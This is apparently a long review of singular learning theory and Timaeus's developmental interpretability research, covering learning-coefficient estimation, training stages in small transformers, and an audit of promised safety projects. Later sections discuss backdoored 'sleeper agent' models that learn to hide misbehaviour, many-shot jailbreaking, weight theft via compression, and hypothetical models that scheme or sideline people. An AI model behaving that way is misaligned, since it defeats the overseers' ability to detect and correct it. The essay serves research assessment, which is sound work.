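The evidence for the volume hypothesis is mixed. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares networks trained with SGD to randomly sampled ones. Making the networks wider significantly improved generalisation under SGD, which the paper attributes to SGD's bias. Making them deeper harmed generalisation similarly in both kinds of network, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. For matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network, *Do Neural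 Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails when a network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that the amount of data matters too. They estimated how many settings of a binary network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-based learning generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage usually shrank as the training set grew. This may explain why earlier experiments with datasets of different sizes seemed to contradict each other. It also suggests that volume predicts generalisation least reliably when data are scarce, which is when generalisation is most puzzling.

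A second line of work studies the path that SGD takes. Training on small batches adds noise to every step. Cullen and colleagues set out the standard argument that, with small steps and small batches, this noise makes SGD settle into a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than the ordinary posterior does. The argument assumes that the noise varies slowly across parameter space. It also explains little when there is no batch noise. The network that learned addition modulo 113 used every training example at every step, and it still stopped relying on memorised answers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, cites another derivation, which treats SGD as an approximation of a Bayesian update rule.

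Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, account for the possibility that SGD cannot reach some good solutions. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material. λ describes how much space there is in a region, and a second number, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads through it. This is close to the kind of quantity Kosoy had hoped for. In their model, SGD settles into a tempered posterior that depends on which regions it can reach.

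To test this, they trained many copies of a small network on an artificial dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate Bayesian posterior did. The two distributions were nearly identical after they applied the correction their theory prescribes. However, they chose the correction's scale by checking how well the theory's predictions matched the SGD results, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also assume that training reaches an approximate steady state, and their theory does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

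The most direct mathematical support comes from *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026). Larsson studies an idealised form of SGD, with equally strong noise in every direction, after it has reached zero loss and as the learning rate becomes very small. The results suggest that this process drifts towards solutions with lower λ, and towards higher multiplicity where λ is equal.

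The loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along two crossing lines, shows how this works. On the line w₁ = 0, λ is 1/2, and on the line w₂ = 0 it is 1/4. A process that starts on the line w₁ = 0 moves along it at random, but with an average drift towards the crossing of 2 divided by the distance to the crossing. The drift becomes so strong near the crossing that the process cannot avoid reaching it. The process then moves onto the line w₂ = 0, where λ is lower, and never leaves. The loss is zero throughout, so only the noise and the shape of the loss around the two lines can account for the move.

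This is a reason to expect noisy training, and not just an ideal Bayesian learner, to favour low λ. Larsson has not yet proved that the idealised SGD converges to the process he describes. The results also require an analytic loss and do not cover more realistic kinds of noise. They concern the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theorems concern the loss on the whole distribution as the data grow.

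They also apply only to solutions connected by a continuous path of equally good parameter settings. A region of high loss could separate an honest model from one that only pretends to be honest, and then the outcome might depend more on which one training reached first than on which had the lower λ.

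## Tests of the theory on small networks, 2023 to 2025

Researchers at Melbourne and Timaeus tested the theory on networks small enough to study closely. These networks had no goals, honesty, deception or other alignment property to measure, so the experiments bear only on the first two steps of the 2023 theory of impact. Those steps are that important structure forms in phase transitions and that the learning coefficient can detect these transitions.

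### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues start at a trained setting w*, move randomly around it, and record how much the loss rises. If many nearby settings are almost as good, the loss rises only a little and the coefficient is low.

Their sampler visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

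e^(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L_n is the loss on n examples. The factor β, which they set to 1/log n, weakens the influence of the data so that the sampler ranges more widely. γ is the strength of a pull back towards w*, which keeps the estimate local. To draw the samples, a computer takes noisy gradient steps, a method called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics:

w ← w − (η/2)·[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

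L_m is the loss on a small batch of m examples, η is the step size, and the noise has variance η in every direction. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If the volume of settings with an excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the volume with an excess loss of about ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler gives those settings a weight of e^(−nβε). Without the pull, the average excess loss would be λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives a coefficient of about 8.7.

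The user has to choose several settings, and a bad choice can ruin the estimate:

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The sampler has not spread out by the end, and the estimate is too low | The numbers become unstable, and the estimate is too high or meaningless |
| Pull γ | The sampler escapes to a better solution, and the estimate can be negative | The pull drowns out the loss, and the estimate no longer reflects its shape |
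| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | Computing time is wasted |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important of these. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim in choosing γ as sampling a region large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima, but nobody knows the boundary of that region in advance.

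The best check on the method uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. They can only compute linear functions, but their parameter spaces are highly singular, and Miki Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely matched the exact values across this range, even when gradient descent had found w*. In a small ReLU network, the estimates also agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step.

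These checks used data generated by a network of the same kind as the one tested, so the theory's assumptions held automatically. It is unclear whether they hold for real data. Lau and colleagues also conjecture, but have not fully proved, that the pull towards w* leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable values of γ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, which proposes a rival measure of volume, calls the pull "ad-hoc" and objects that the sampler needs many passes through the data to settle.

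For practical networks there are no exact values to compare with, so researchers compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on a dataset of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower coefficient and higher test accuracy. Most of these networks had a training loss of zero, but their differences were already visible in test accuracy, and the coefficient was a possible explanation for them.

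### Phase transitions in a toy model

The sharpest test of the theory used a network with 18 parameters, the toy model of superposition that Chen and colleagues studied. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in its main solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. The hexagon solution represents all six inputs, while the pentagon solution represents only five.

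For these two solutions, λ is half the number of parameters that matter. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, which leaves 17 such parameters for the hexagon, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the ignored input's two weights and its bias can also vary freely, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The pentagon has a higher loss, at 0.069 compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. A Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the pentagon when it has few examples and the hexagon when it has many.

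The free energy formula predicted the switch at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues then drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700. This answers the doubt about whether the formula can describe a jump at a realistic sample size, at least in this network and above about 400 examples, where the team could classify the samples reliably.

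The theory made a real prediction, and it was correct. But the prediction tests the trade-off between accuracy and complexity more than the algebraic geometry that sets Watanabe's theory apart. According to the paper, simpler techniques are enough to derive the formula for solutions like these, where λ is half the number of constrained directions.

The results for gradient descent were less direct. Chen and colleagues started some runs near a square arrangement, to make transitions easier to see, and others from posterior samples. The loss plateaued at levels matching the solutions they had already classified, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient. They proposed that Bayesian transitions underlie the transitions in training, and their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they listed. However, they never saw gradient descent move from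 the pentagon to the hexagon, the one jump whose position they had predicted and confirmed. Some runs moved from the pentagon to a variant with a slightly lower loss.

Simpler measures would have revealed the same transitions in training. The loss curve showed every drop, and a drawing of the six arrows showed what had changed. The coefficient added evidence that the network was moving towards more complex solutions. The estimates were in the right order, but some for the most singular solutions were negative, which is impossible for a true λ, so they supported only relative comparisons.

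### Stages that the loss curve hides

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that the coefficient can reveal something less obvious. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they trained two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. Each of its training sequences contained input-output pairs generated by a new hidden linear rule, and the model had to work out the rule from these pairs to predict the next output.

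The team estimated the coefficient on copies of each model saved throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages for each model. They then looked for matching changes in behaviour and internal structure.

| Model | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | Learns which token (word or piece of a word) tends to follow which |
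| Language | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use position |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Starts to form heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn from context |
| Language | 17,000 to 50,000 | None found |
| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
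| Regression | 40,000 to 126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, as many weights in one layer collapse to zero |
| Regression | 126,000 to 320,000 | Gets worse still on such inputs, as the collapse spreads |
| Regression | 320,000 onwards | None found |

The theory gave a reason to look for plateaus in the coefficient, but it did not predict how many stages there would be, when they would occur, or what the models would learn in them. The team determined these afterwards, using measurements designed for each task, several of which came from Anthropic's earlier work on induction heads. The division into stages also depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat they require a plateau to be. Still, it was fairly stable across five runs of each model from different starting points, with the first four language stages and all five regression stages appearing every time.

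The loss shows two of the four boundaries in the regression model, but does not clearly show those in the language model. Statistics based on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves, revealed only one of the four regression boundaries. In a later comparison on the language model, the Hessian's trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, revealed two of the boundaries but did not reveal the one at 6,500 steps, just before the previous-token heads begin to form.

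Someone who already knew about induction heads could have tracked them directly, with less computation and a clearer result. The coefficient has the advantage that it can be used without that knowledge, so it is a reasonable candidate for the task-independent progress measure that Nanda and colleagues wanted. It shows that something has changed, but researchers then have to find out what. Estimating it for the language model also took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, while Lau and colleagues could train a model of the same design in about half an hour. Using fewer samples later reduced the estimation to about two hours of processor time per run.

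Other researchers found, without using singular learning theory, that internal changes in a model show up as changes in its complexity. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and others, in which two measures of complexity spiked as a language model began to represent syntax.

There are also reasons to doubt that the estimates are values of λ at all. The definition requires a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues admit that it is surprising the method works there and leave the explanation open. The pull towards w* causes another difficulty. In theory λ ignores steepness, and every direction in which the loss is an ordinary parabola adds 1/2. With the pull, a direction with curvature h adds only

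½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

For the language model, nβ was about 22 and γ was 100. A direction with a curvature of 4.6 would then add half of what it should to the estimate, and flatter directions would add less. The estimate therefore mixes λ with curvature. Curvature alone does not explain it, since the coefficient and the Hessian statistics moved in opposite directions during parts of the regression run. Still, it is safer to treat the curve as an empirical measure inspired by the theory than as a measurement of the quantity in Watanabe's theorems.

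### When the coefficient falls

In these runs, complexity fell during the language model's third stage, from 6,500 to 8,500 steps, and during the regression model's third and fourth stages. Murfet described these stages of falling complexity to Greenblatt as a successful prediction. The paper's account is more cautious and calls a full theoretical explanation of them an open problem.

These stages do not fit the Bayesian transitions Chen and colleagues had confirmed, in which the coefficient has to rise. According to the leading terms of the formula, a Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start, so the network must have reached the worse one first because of the path gradient descent took.

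The two regression stages are also the closest these experiments came to a safety problem. The model kept improving on typical sequences while getting worse on unusual ones, so a developer who watched only the average loss would have seen nothing wrong. The falling coefficient would have given that developer a reason to look more closely, but it would not have shown that the model was becoming fragile. The team discovered that by testing the model on large inputs.

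### Telling attention heads apart

A single estimate for a whole network cannot show where in the network a change happened. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues adapted the estimate in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). To measure one component, they let the sampler change only that component's weights. To measure how much a component matters for one kind of data, they calculated the loss on that data alone.

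They applied this to the 16 attention heads in the 3-million-parameter language model and plotted each head's coefficient throughout training. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves, and the groups matched the types the team had assigned by studying the heads' behaviour. Two heads attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token, and two are induction heads. The other 11 mostly store common sequences of tokens, which the team calls multigrams. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher coefficients, while induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low ones.

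The theory did not imply that the curves would sort the heads by function, and the team wrote that this was not obvious in advance. The team did make two predictions about computer code, which constantly repeats names and syntax. They expected the coefficient, when measured on code, to rise for induction heads and fall for heads that store sequences uncommon in code. Both predictions were correct. They relied on interpreting λ as the amount of information a component holds about the data, but a researcher could have guessed the same results from what the heads do.

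Less predictably, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text but different ones on code, which suggested that one of them had specialised in patterns typical of code. The team then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions worsened most. Disabling the head with the higher coefficient most affected predictions that involved more punctuation and special characters. The curves also indicated that this head had formed several thousand steps after the other, and a separate test of learning from context supported this.

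The coefficient also led Wang and colleagues to a mechanism nobody had described before, which is better evidence that the method is useful than finding induction heads again. Some first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple sequences partway through training. The team suspected that these heads had begun to support heads in the second layer, and confirmed this by blocking the path between them. One second-layer head that closes brackets came to depend on this support when the brackets were nested.

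Simpler methods would have found some of this. Disabling heads and measuring the damage clearly identified the previous-token heads, the current-token head and one induction head, but not the other. The Hessian trace is easier to tune and separated the first-layer heads fairly well, but in the second layer its curve for one induction head looked much like those of the heads that store sequences. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the coefficient gave the clearest picture, though in transformers they trust only its ranking of the heads, not its exact values.

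### A general solution that does not last

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied a change opposite to grokking. They used the regression task again, but drew the hidden rules from a limited set. When the variety of rules was intermediate, the transformer first behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any linear rule. It later switched from this general solution to one specialised to the rules in its training data.

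The free energy formula offers an explanation. The specialised solution predicts the training data better but is more complex, so it should be favoured only after enough evidence has accumulated, as solution B was in the earlier example. Carroll and colleagues measured the coefficient of their transformers, and the results supported this account.

The account could have failed, since it requires the specialised solution to have the higher coefficient. But researchers used the theory to explain a pattern, not to forecast when a particular network would switch. They could also see the change without the coefficient, through a principal component analysis of the training runs. Anyone who suspected that the transformer was doing ridge regression could compare its predictions with the standard formula.

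The result also counts against the hope that the theory's preference for low λ would keep networks simple and general. With enough data, the formula favours whichever solution fits the training distribution best, even if another solution has a lower λ. A model might handle unfamiliar tasks well halfway through training and lose that ability by the end, even as its training loss improves.

### The failure modes of 2023, revisited

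Lau and colleagues published their paper at AISTATS 2025, a conference on AI and statistics, and Wang and colleagues published theirs at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper by Chen and colleagues was still a preprint in early 2025. Acceptance at these mainstream venues is evidence that the methods are sound and of interest to the field, but not much evidence about safety, which the reviewers had no particular reason to assess.

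The experiments partly address the concerns in the original agenda that transitions might be too rare, too frequent, too large or too isolated to be useful.

These tests best answer the worry that transitions are too large. Wang and colleagues traced changes to individual attention heads and showed that two heads of the same type developed at different times. But they knew in advance which components to measure, because a transformer is already divided into heads. A structure spread over many heads would be harder to isolate, and in the regression model the weight collapse spread from one layer to others.

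It is still unclear whether transitions are too infrequent. Some important structures, including induction heads, did form in recognisable stages. But the method divides all of training into stages regardless of what happens, so the stages don't measure how much of the structure forms suddenly. The heads that later made up the induction circuit had begun to work together one stage earlier, with no measurable effect on the model's output. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce plateaus in the coefficient, and expect changes in bigger models to be more gradual. The method could therefore miss a dangerous change that was small or slow.

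Five stages are few enough to examine one by one, and the researchers interpreted each with measurements built for structures they already knew or could guess. This may be harder in large models. Even these 16 heads changed at different times, and a large model has far more components. The experiments don't show how to decide which of thousands of small changes deserve attention.

The circuit for nested brackets shows that researchers can sometimes connect developments in different parts of a network. But this is one connection in a model with 16 attention heads, far short of the agenda's goal of reconstructing a whole network from the history of its transitions.

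The conjecture behind all four worries also remains unproven for transformers. Chen and colleagues showed that the posterior jumps between solutions in a network with 18 parameters. Nobody showed the same for the stages of the language model, and Hoogland and colleagues write that the link between Bayesian learning and stages in deep learning "remains to be understood".

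## The safety promises of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Timaeus wrote that its investments in basic science "are to be judged relative to that end goal", meaning alignment. Experiments on small networks could not meet that standard. Over the next year and a half, it gave a new account of how the science should help and promised a series of safety applications. Most had deadlines, which have now passed.

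### From training data to behaviour

The 2023 agenda relied on catching phase transitions as they happened. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper from February 2025, starts from the choice of training data instead. Like Hoogland's formula Alignment ⊆ Capabilities, it rests on the observation that most current alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. Data affect behaviour only indirectly, through a chain:

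1. Patterns in the data determine the shape of the loss, including which solutions are good and how much slack each one has.
2. That shape guides the course of training.
3. The course of training determines which algorithm the finished model runs.
4. The algorithm determines what the model does in situations that its training did not cover.

If researchers understood this chain well enough, they could work backwards from the behaviour they want to the data that would produce it. Developers now choose data by trial and error. The paper's long-term aims are to interpret the structures inside a model and to shape them by designing the data, an approach it calls patterning.

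Phase transitions matter much less in this version. Timaeus had already begun to call the changes it found in transformers "developmental stages", because they were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The new theory of impact is also closer to what AI companies do, since they choose training data all the time. But it needs stronger science, because choosing data safely requires predictions that hold through all four links, whereas a tool that only detected changes could have been useful under the 2023 agenda.

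The fourth link has the weakest support, and safety depends on it most. The paper takes the position that models generalise differently because they run different algorithms, but it acknowledges that the connection between internal structure and generalisation "remains to be mathematically clarified". It also acknowledges a difficulty with reinforcement learning, where a model's own actions produce some of its training data. This turns the chain into a loop, and the usual theorems, which assume independent examples from a fixed source, no longer apply directly.

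### Why a simpler solution might win

The paper's most specific argument is that developers could specify aligned behaviour perfectly and still not get it. Suppose that the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. There may also be a shortcut, a rough rule that gives the right behaviour on most examples and fails on the hard cases. Its loss is slightly higher, but its λ is lower. This is the contest between solutions A and B again, with the simple solution A now misaligned. If the lower-order terms cancel, a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut as long as

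n / log n < (λ of aligned solution − λ of shortcut) / (loss of shortcut − loss of aligned solution)

For example, suppose the aligned solution's λ is higher by 1,000 and the shortcut incurs one extra unit of loss on one example in every thousand. The right-hand side is then 1,000 / 0.001, or a million, and the learner favors the shortcut until it has seen about 16.6 million examples. The switch comes later if the shortcut fails more rarely. If it fails on only one example in 100,000, the learner switches after about 2.1 billion examples.

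The inequality follows from Watanabe's theorems when their conditions hold. Whether it describes a real danger depends on questions the theorems don't settle, including whether the misaligned solution is simpler than the aligned one. The paper assumes it is, because human values involve many edge cases and subtle distinctions, so a heuristic that ignores them should need fewer effective parameters. That is plausible, but the paper does not test this by measuring λ for an aligned solution and a misaligned one.

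Murfet considered the opposite case in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. Many people in AI safety expect a preference for simplicity to help. They reason that a scheming model needs machinery to plan a takeover as well as machinery to do its task, so pressure towards simplicity should remove the dangerous part. Murfet thought this might be reasonable but was too imprecise to deserve much confidence, and offered the Windrush scandal as a counterexample. Britain had allowed people from the Caribbean to settle without papers, and later required papers for access to services. Officials applied the rule crudely and deported some people whom the state had let in. Murfet saw this as a simplification of what the policy was meant to do.

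Both stories use "simple" in its everyday sense, and Skalse's exchange with Murfet had already shown that λ does not always match that sense. If the aligned solution had the lower λ as well as the lower loss, a Bayesian learner would prefer it at every sample size, and the problem would disappear.

The amount of data also matters, because the formula predicts that a model will learn what developers specified, rather than the shortcut, once the number of examples, n, is large enough. The shortcut is a more realistic threat in safety fine-tuning, which uses relatively few examples. But a model enters fine-tuning with everything it learned in pretraining, so it is hard to say what n should be.

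The last assumption is that gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner, with n growing as training goes on. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and supports it with the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers learned a simple solution before a more complex and accurate one. According to Murfet, many of the transformers kept the simple solution throughout training, even though the complex one had a lower loss. This is evidence that training can settle on something simpler than the data specify. In that experiment, though, the simple solution was also the general one, so the simplification was desirable for anyone who wanted the model to handle new tasks.

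The paper also warns that a model can learn patterns that are accurate, rather than shortcuts, but still lead to undesirable behaviour. Certain subgoals are useful for almost any goal, so a model might learn to pursue them whatever its task. A highly capable model might also learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and sideline them without ever contradicting them. More data would not correct such a model, because what it learned is true. Someone would have to understand how the pattern turns into behaviour and intervene there. The paper calls for this kind of understanding, but concedes that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

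### The promises and their outcomes

In a 2024 funding proposal on Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to apply the local learning coefficient to practical safety problems. The proposal listed five projects, each with a conference deadline. Early the next year, Timaeus (2025) announced two projects with UK AISI and set a deadline for improving the safety of frontier models, the most capable available. In July 2025, Hoogland announced three more posts on what the theory could do for safety.

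| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how easily further training reverses safety fine-tuning | January or February 2025 | None reported |
| Study many-shot jailbreaking | January or February 2025 | Dropped, with a paper on related questions in July 2026 |
| Study why safety training fails to remove hidden bad behaviour | May 2025 | Changed into the argument of the position paper |
| Detect backdoors | May 2025 | Not built, though someone else completed a similar project |
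| Produce a safety evaluation that looks inside the model | September 2025 | Changed into singular psychometrics |
| Tell memorised from general test performance (singular psychometrics) | April 2025 | Code released, results not published |
| Analyse weight theft through the limits of compression | April 2025 | Compression paper in October 2025, with the security analysis left to future work |
| Improve the safety of current frontier models | 6 to 12 months from early 2025 | None listed in the August 2026 update |
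| Write posts on interpretability, alignment and present-day safety | No date | Apparently none published |

Hoogland reported most of these outcomes in an update on the Manifund page in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped, and apologised for the delay. Hoogland said that not all the projects were attempted because the proposal had raised $80,680, or 12% of the request, and because priorities had changed.

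Lack of money explains only part of it, since Timaeus had around $2.5 million for 2025 from all sources, nearly four times what the proposal asked for. The team also chose which safety work to do first, perhaps sensibly. Its earlier progress report on Manifund says that other research had opened up new possibilities and that the team decided to go straight to the last project on the list, the evaluation.

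The most serious loss was the project on hidden bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had trained "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Adversarial training was supposed to remove the backdoor, but it taught a model to respond to a more specific trigger instead. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that gradient descent tends to make simple modifications, and that hiding the behaviour may be simpler than unlearning it. Timaeus planned to examine this with the free energy formula and with coefficients measured on parts of the network. That experiment would have suited the argument about dangerous shortcuts best, because the model really did misbehave and researchers could have tested the conjecture about simplicity by measurement. Timaeus instead developed the conceptual side into the position paper, and the experiment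 is still missing. The applied side continues in the work on patterning.

The plan for a backdoor detector had a more encouraging outcome. The idea was that a model with a backdoor might compute its answers differently on slightly different kinds of input, and that measuring a coefficient on each kind would reveal this. Timaeus did not build the detector, but according to Hoogland, someone else independently completed a similar project. It used the Bayesian influence function, which measures how training examples affect a model's behaviour and is closely related to the coefficient. A tool from this family therefore seems to have worked on a recognised safety problem.

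Many-shot jailbreaking means filling a long prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests until the real model does the same. Timaeus had hoped to study how a model's method of computation changes over such a prompt. Hoogland points instead to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), a paper on steering model behavior. It describes such methods as useful for safety testing but also possibly helpful to people searching for harmful prompts.

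Singular psychometrics came closest to something evaluators could use. Two models can get the same test score even if one has memorised the answers and the other can work them out. A memorised solution should take more information to store, so it might have a higher learning coefficient. Telling the two apart would matter for safety whenever a good score is the reason for trusting a model, although companies that measure ordinary capabilities have the same problem. In early 2025 Timaeus expected to finish this work by the end of March.

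*Analysis Tools for Singular Psychometrics*, a code repository from Gradient Institute, Timaeus's Australian partner on the project, contains programs for comparing a model's loss with its learning coefficient during training and for finding groups of abilities that develop together. It also cites a 2025 manuscript, *Psychometrics for Pythia*, but Hoogland says the team never published the project. The stated reason is that other researchers had independently taken up key ideas, such as item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. But item response theory is part of ordinary psychometrics. The part of the project that depended on singular learning theory was using the learning coefficient to distinguish memorisation from understanding, and the adoption of item response theory by others does not settle whether that works.

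The promise about frontier models was the most ambitious. In early 2025 Timaeus aimed to demonstrate "concrete safety improvements" within a year, and to scale its methods to tens of billions of parameters, possibly hundreds of billions. A few months later, Murfet told The Cognitive Revolution that the team had studied models of up to seven billion parameters. Hoogland's August 2026 update mentions no improvement to a frontier model, though it covers only the projects in the 2024 proposal. Hoogland also gave a talk in September 2025 on interpretability and alignment, the subjects of two of the three posts.

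The published work from this list consists of theory and general measurements. Timaeus has not reported completing any of the projects that required a backdoored model, a jailbreak or a test of how easily safety training can be reversed. Those projects were harder, and research plans often change, but they were the ones that would have applied the theory to misalignment.

### Compression and stolen weights

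The work on weight theft did lead to a paper, six months late. To steal a model, a thief has to copy its weights out of the company's computers, and a smaller file is easier to move unnoticed. A model with 6.9 billion parameters takes up 13.8 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A company that limits outgoing traffic would want to know how small the file can get while the model is still useful.

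Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, approach this through the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as finding a short message. A sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who knows the network's design but not its weights. The sender first transmits a setting of the weights, then the data, encoded with the help of that model. More precise weights make the data cheaper to send but cost more themselves. The best compromise is to specify the weights just precisely enough to keep the excess loss to about 1/n. If a large volume of settings is that good, the sender needs few bits to point to one of them. By the volume law, the message is longer than the shortest one possible by

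λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

This is the penalty from the free energy formula, here interpreted as a message length. For regular models, the main term was already known to be (d/2) log n. The new theorem extends the result to singular models, but still assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

Companies compress models by quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. Urdshals and colleagues connect this to λ with a less formal argument. Rounding puts a grid over parameter space, and they require one cell of the grid to have no more volume than the region where the loss rises by less than ε. The number of bits needed per parameter is then roughly

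(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A cell can have a small enough volume but the wrong shape. For example, if two weights lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect and λ = 1/2. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, or about ten values each. With ten values, w₁ can be wrong by 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The total of 6.6 bits is enough only if w₁ gets all of them, but ordinary rounding splits them equally between the weights.

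The team tested the relation on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved throughout training. For each copy, the team found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 and compared this number with the estimated coefficient. Copies with higher coefficients needed finer grids. Over a large part of training, the points for each model lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

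That figure is less impressive than it looks. The fits leave out some of the copies, and the study excludes everything after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable. In all but the smallest models, the coefficient rises smoothly during training, so it will correlate with anything else that rises during training. The paper reports that plotting the grid size against the training step gives similar curves. It also cites earlier work on this trend by Ouyang and others, *Low-bit quantization favors undertrained LLMs*.

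The tolerance is also a problem, because the theory describes very small tolerances and the experiment lets the loss rise by 0.5. After a rise that large, the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only 61% of the probability it gave before. At that tolerance, the theory's main term is at most half a bit per parameter, but even the coarsest grid in the experiment needs one bit. So the theory can explain the direction of the relation but not its size.

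Curvature could also explain the match. Rounding a weight does more damage where the loss curves steeply, and the estimated coefficient also depends on curvature because the sampler is pulled toward the trained weights. At the settings used here, a direction with curvature below 10 contributes less than half of what it should to the estimate. The two measurements could therefore agree even if neither reflects λ.

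Other kinds of compression gave a looser match. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relation mostly held, but it levelled off late in the training of the largest model. When they removed attention heads at random, the curves were too ragged to compare. The team values the results partly as an independent check on the coefficient in models where its true value is unknown. The results give some support for that use, and the team openly reports how sensitive the estimates are to the sampler's settings.

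The experiments do not establish the lower limit a defender needs, a file size below which no method could preserve the model's dangerous abilities. Rounding the weights of Pythia shows only what one simple method achieves, and a thief could use a better one. Urdshals and colleagues think that private methods probably surpass the published ones. A thief may also want only one ability, such as hacking. The paper points out that much of a model's capacity goes to memorised material that may be irrelevant to a given ability, so a limit based on the loss over general text could be far too high. Its discussion of security is one paragraph in an appendix, which leaves limits for specific capabilities to future work. According to the same appendix, halving a model's memory use can double its commercial value.

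## Reading and steering what networks learn, 2025 to 2026

The position paper's goal was to interpret the structures inside a model and then shape them by choosing its training data. Both steps need a measurement that connects particular data to particular parts of a network. Two months later, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called the susceptibility. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to an outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Here it measures how much a feature of a trained network would respond to a small change in the training data.

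### Susceptibilities

Researchers can calculate a susceptibility without retraining the network by reusing the sampler that estimates the local learning coefficient around the trained weights w*. They choose an observable φ(w), which is any number that depends on the weights, and a kind of data to add.

Suppose that someone replaces a small fraction h of the training data with the new kind. The loss at each setting changes by h·ΔL(w), where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ, written ⟨φ⟩, changes as a result:

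χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The change in the data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by e^(−nβhΔL(w)). Settings that suit the new data gain weight and the others lose it, so ⟨φ⟩ moves only if φ tends to be higher or lower in the settings that gain. For small h, this gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Samples from the original posterior are enough to estimate it.

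To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues vary only that head's weights and use the rise in the overall loss as φ. Multiplying the average of this φ by nβ gives the estimate of the head's learning coefficient, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that coefficient changes with the data. The new data can be as little as a single token in a single context.

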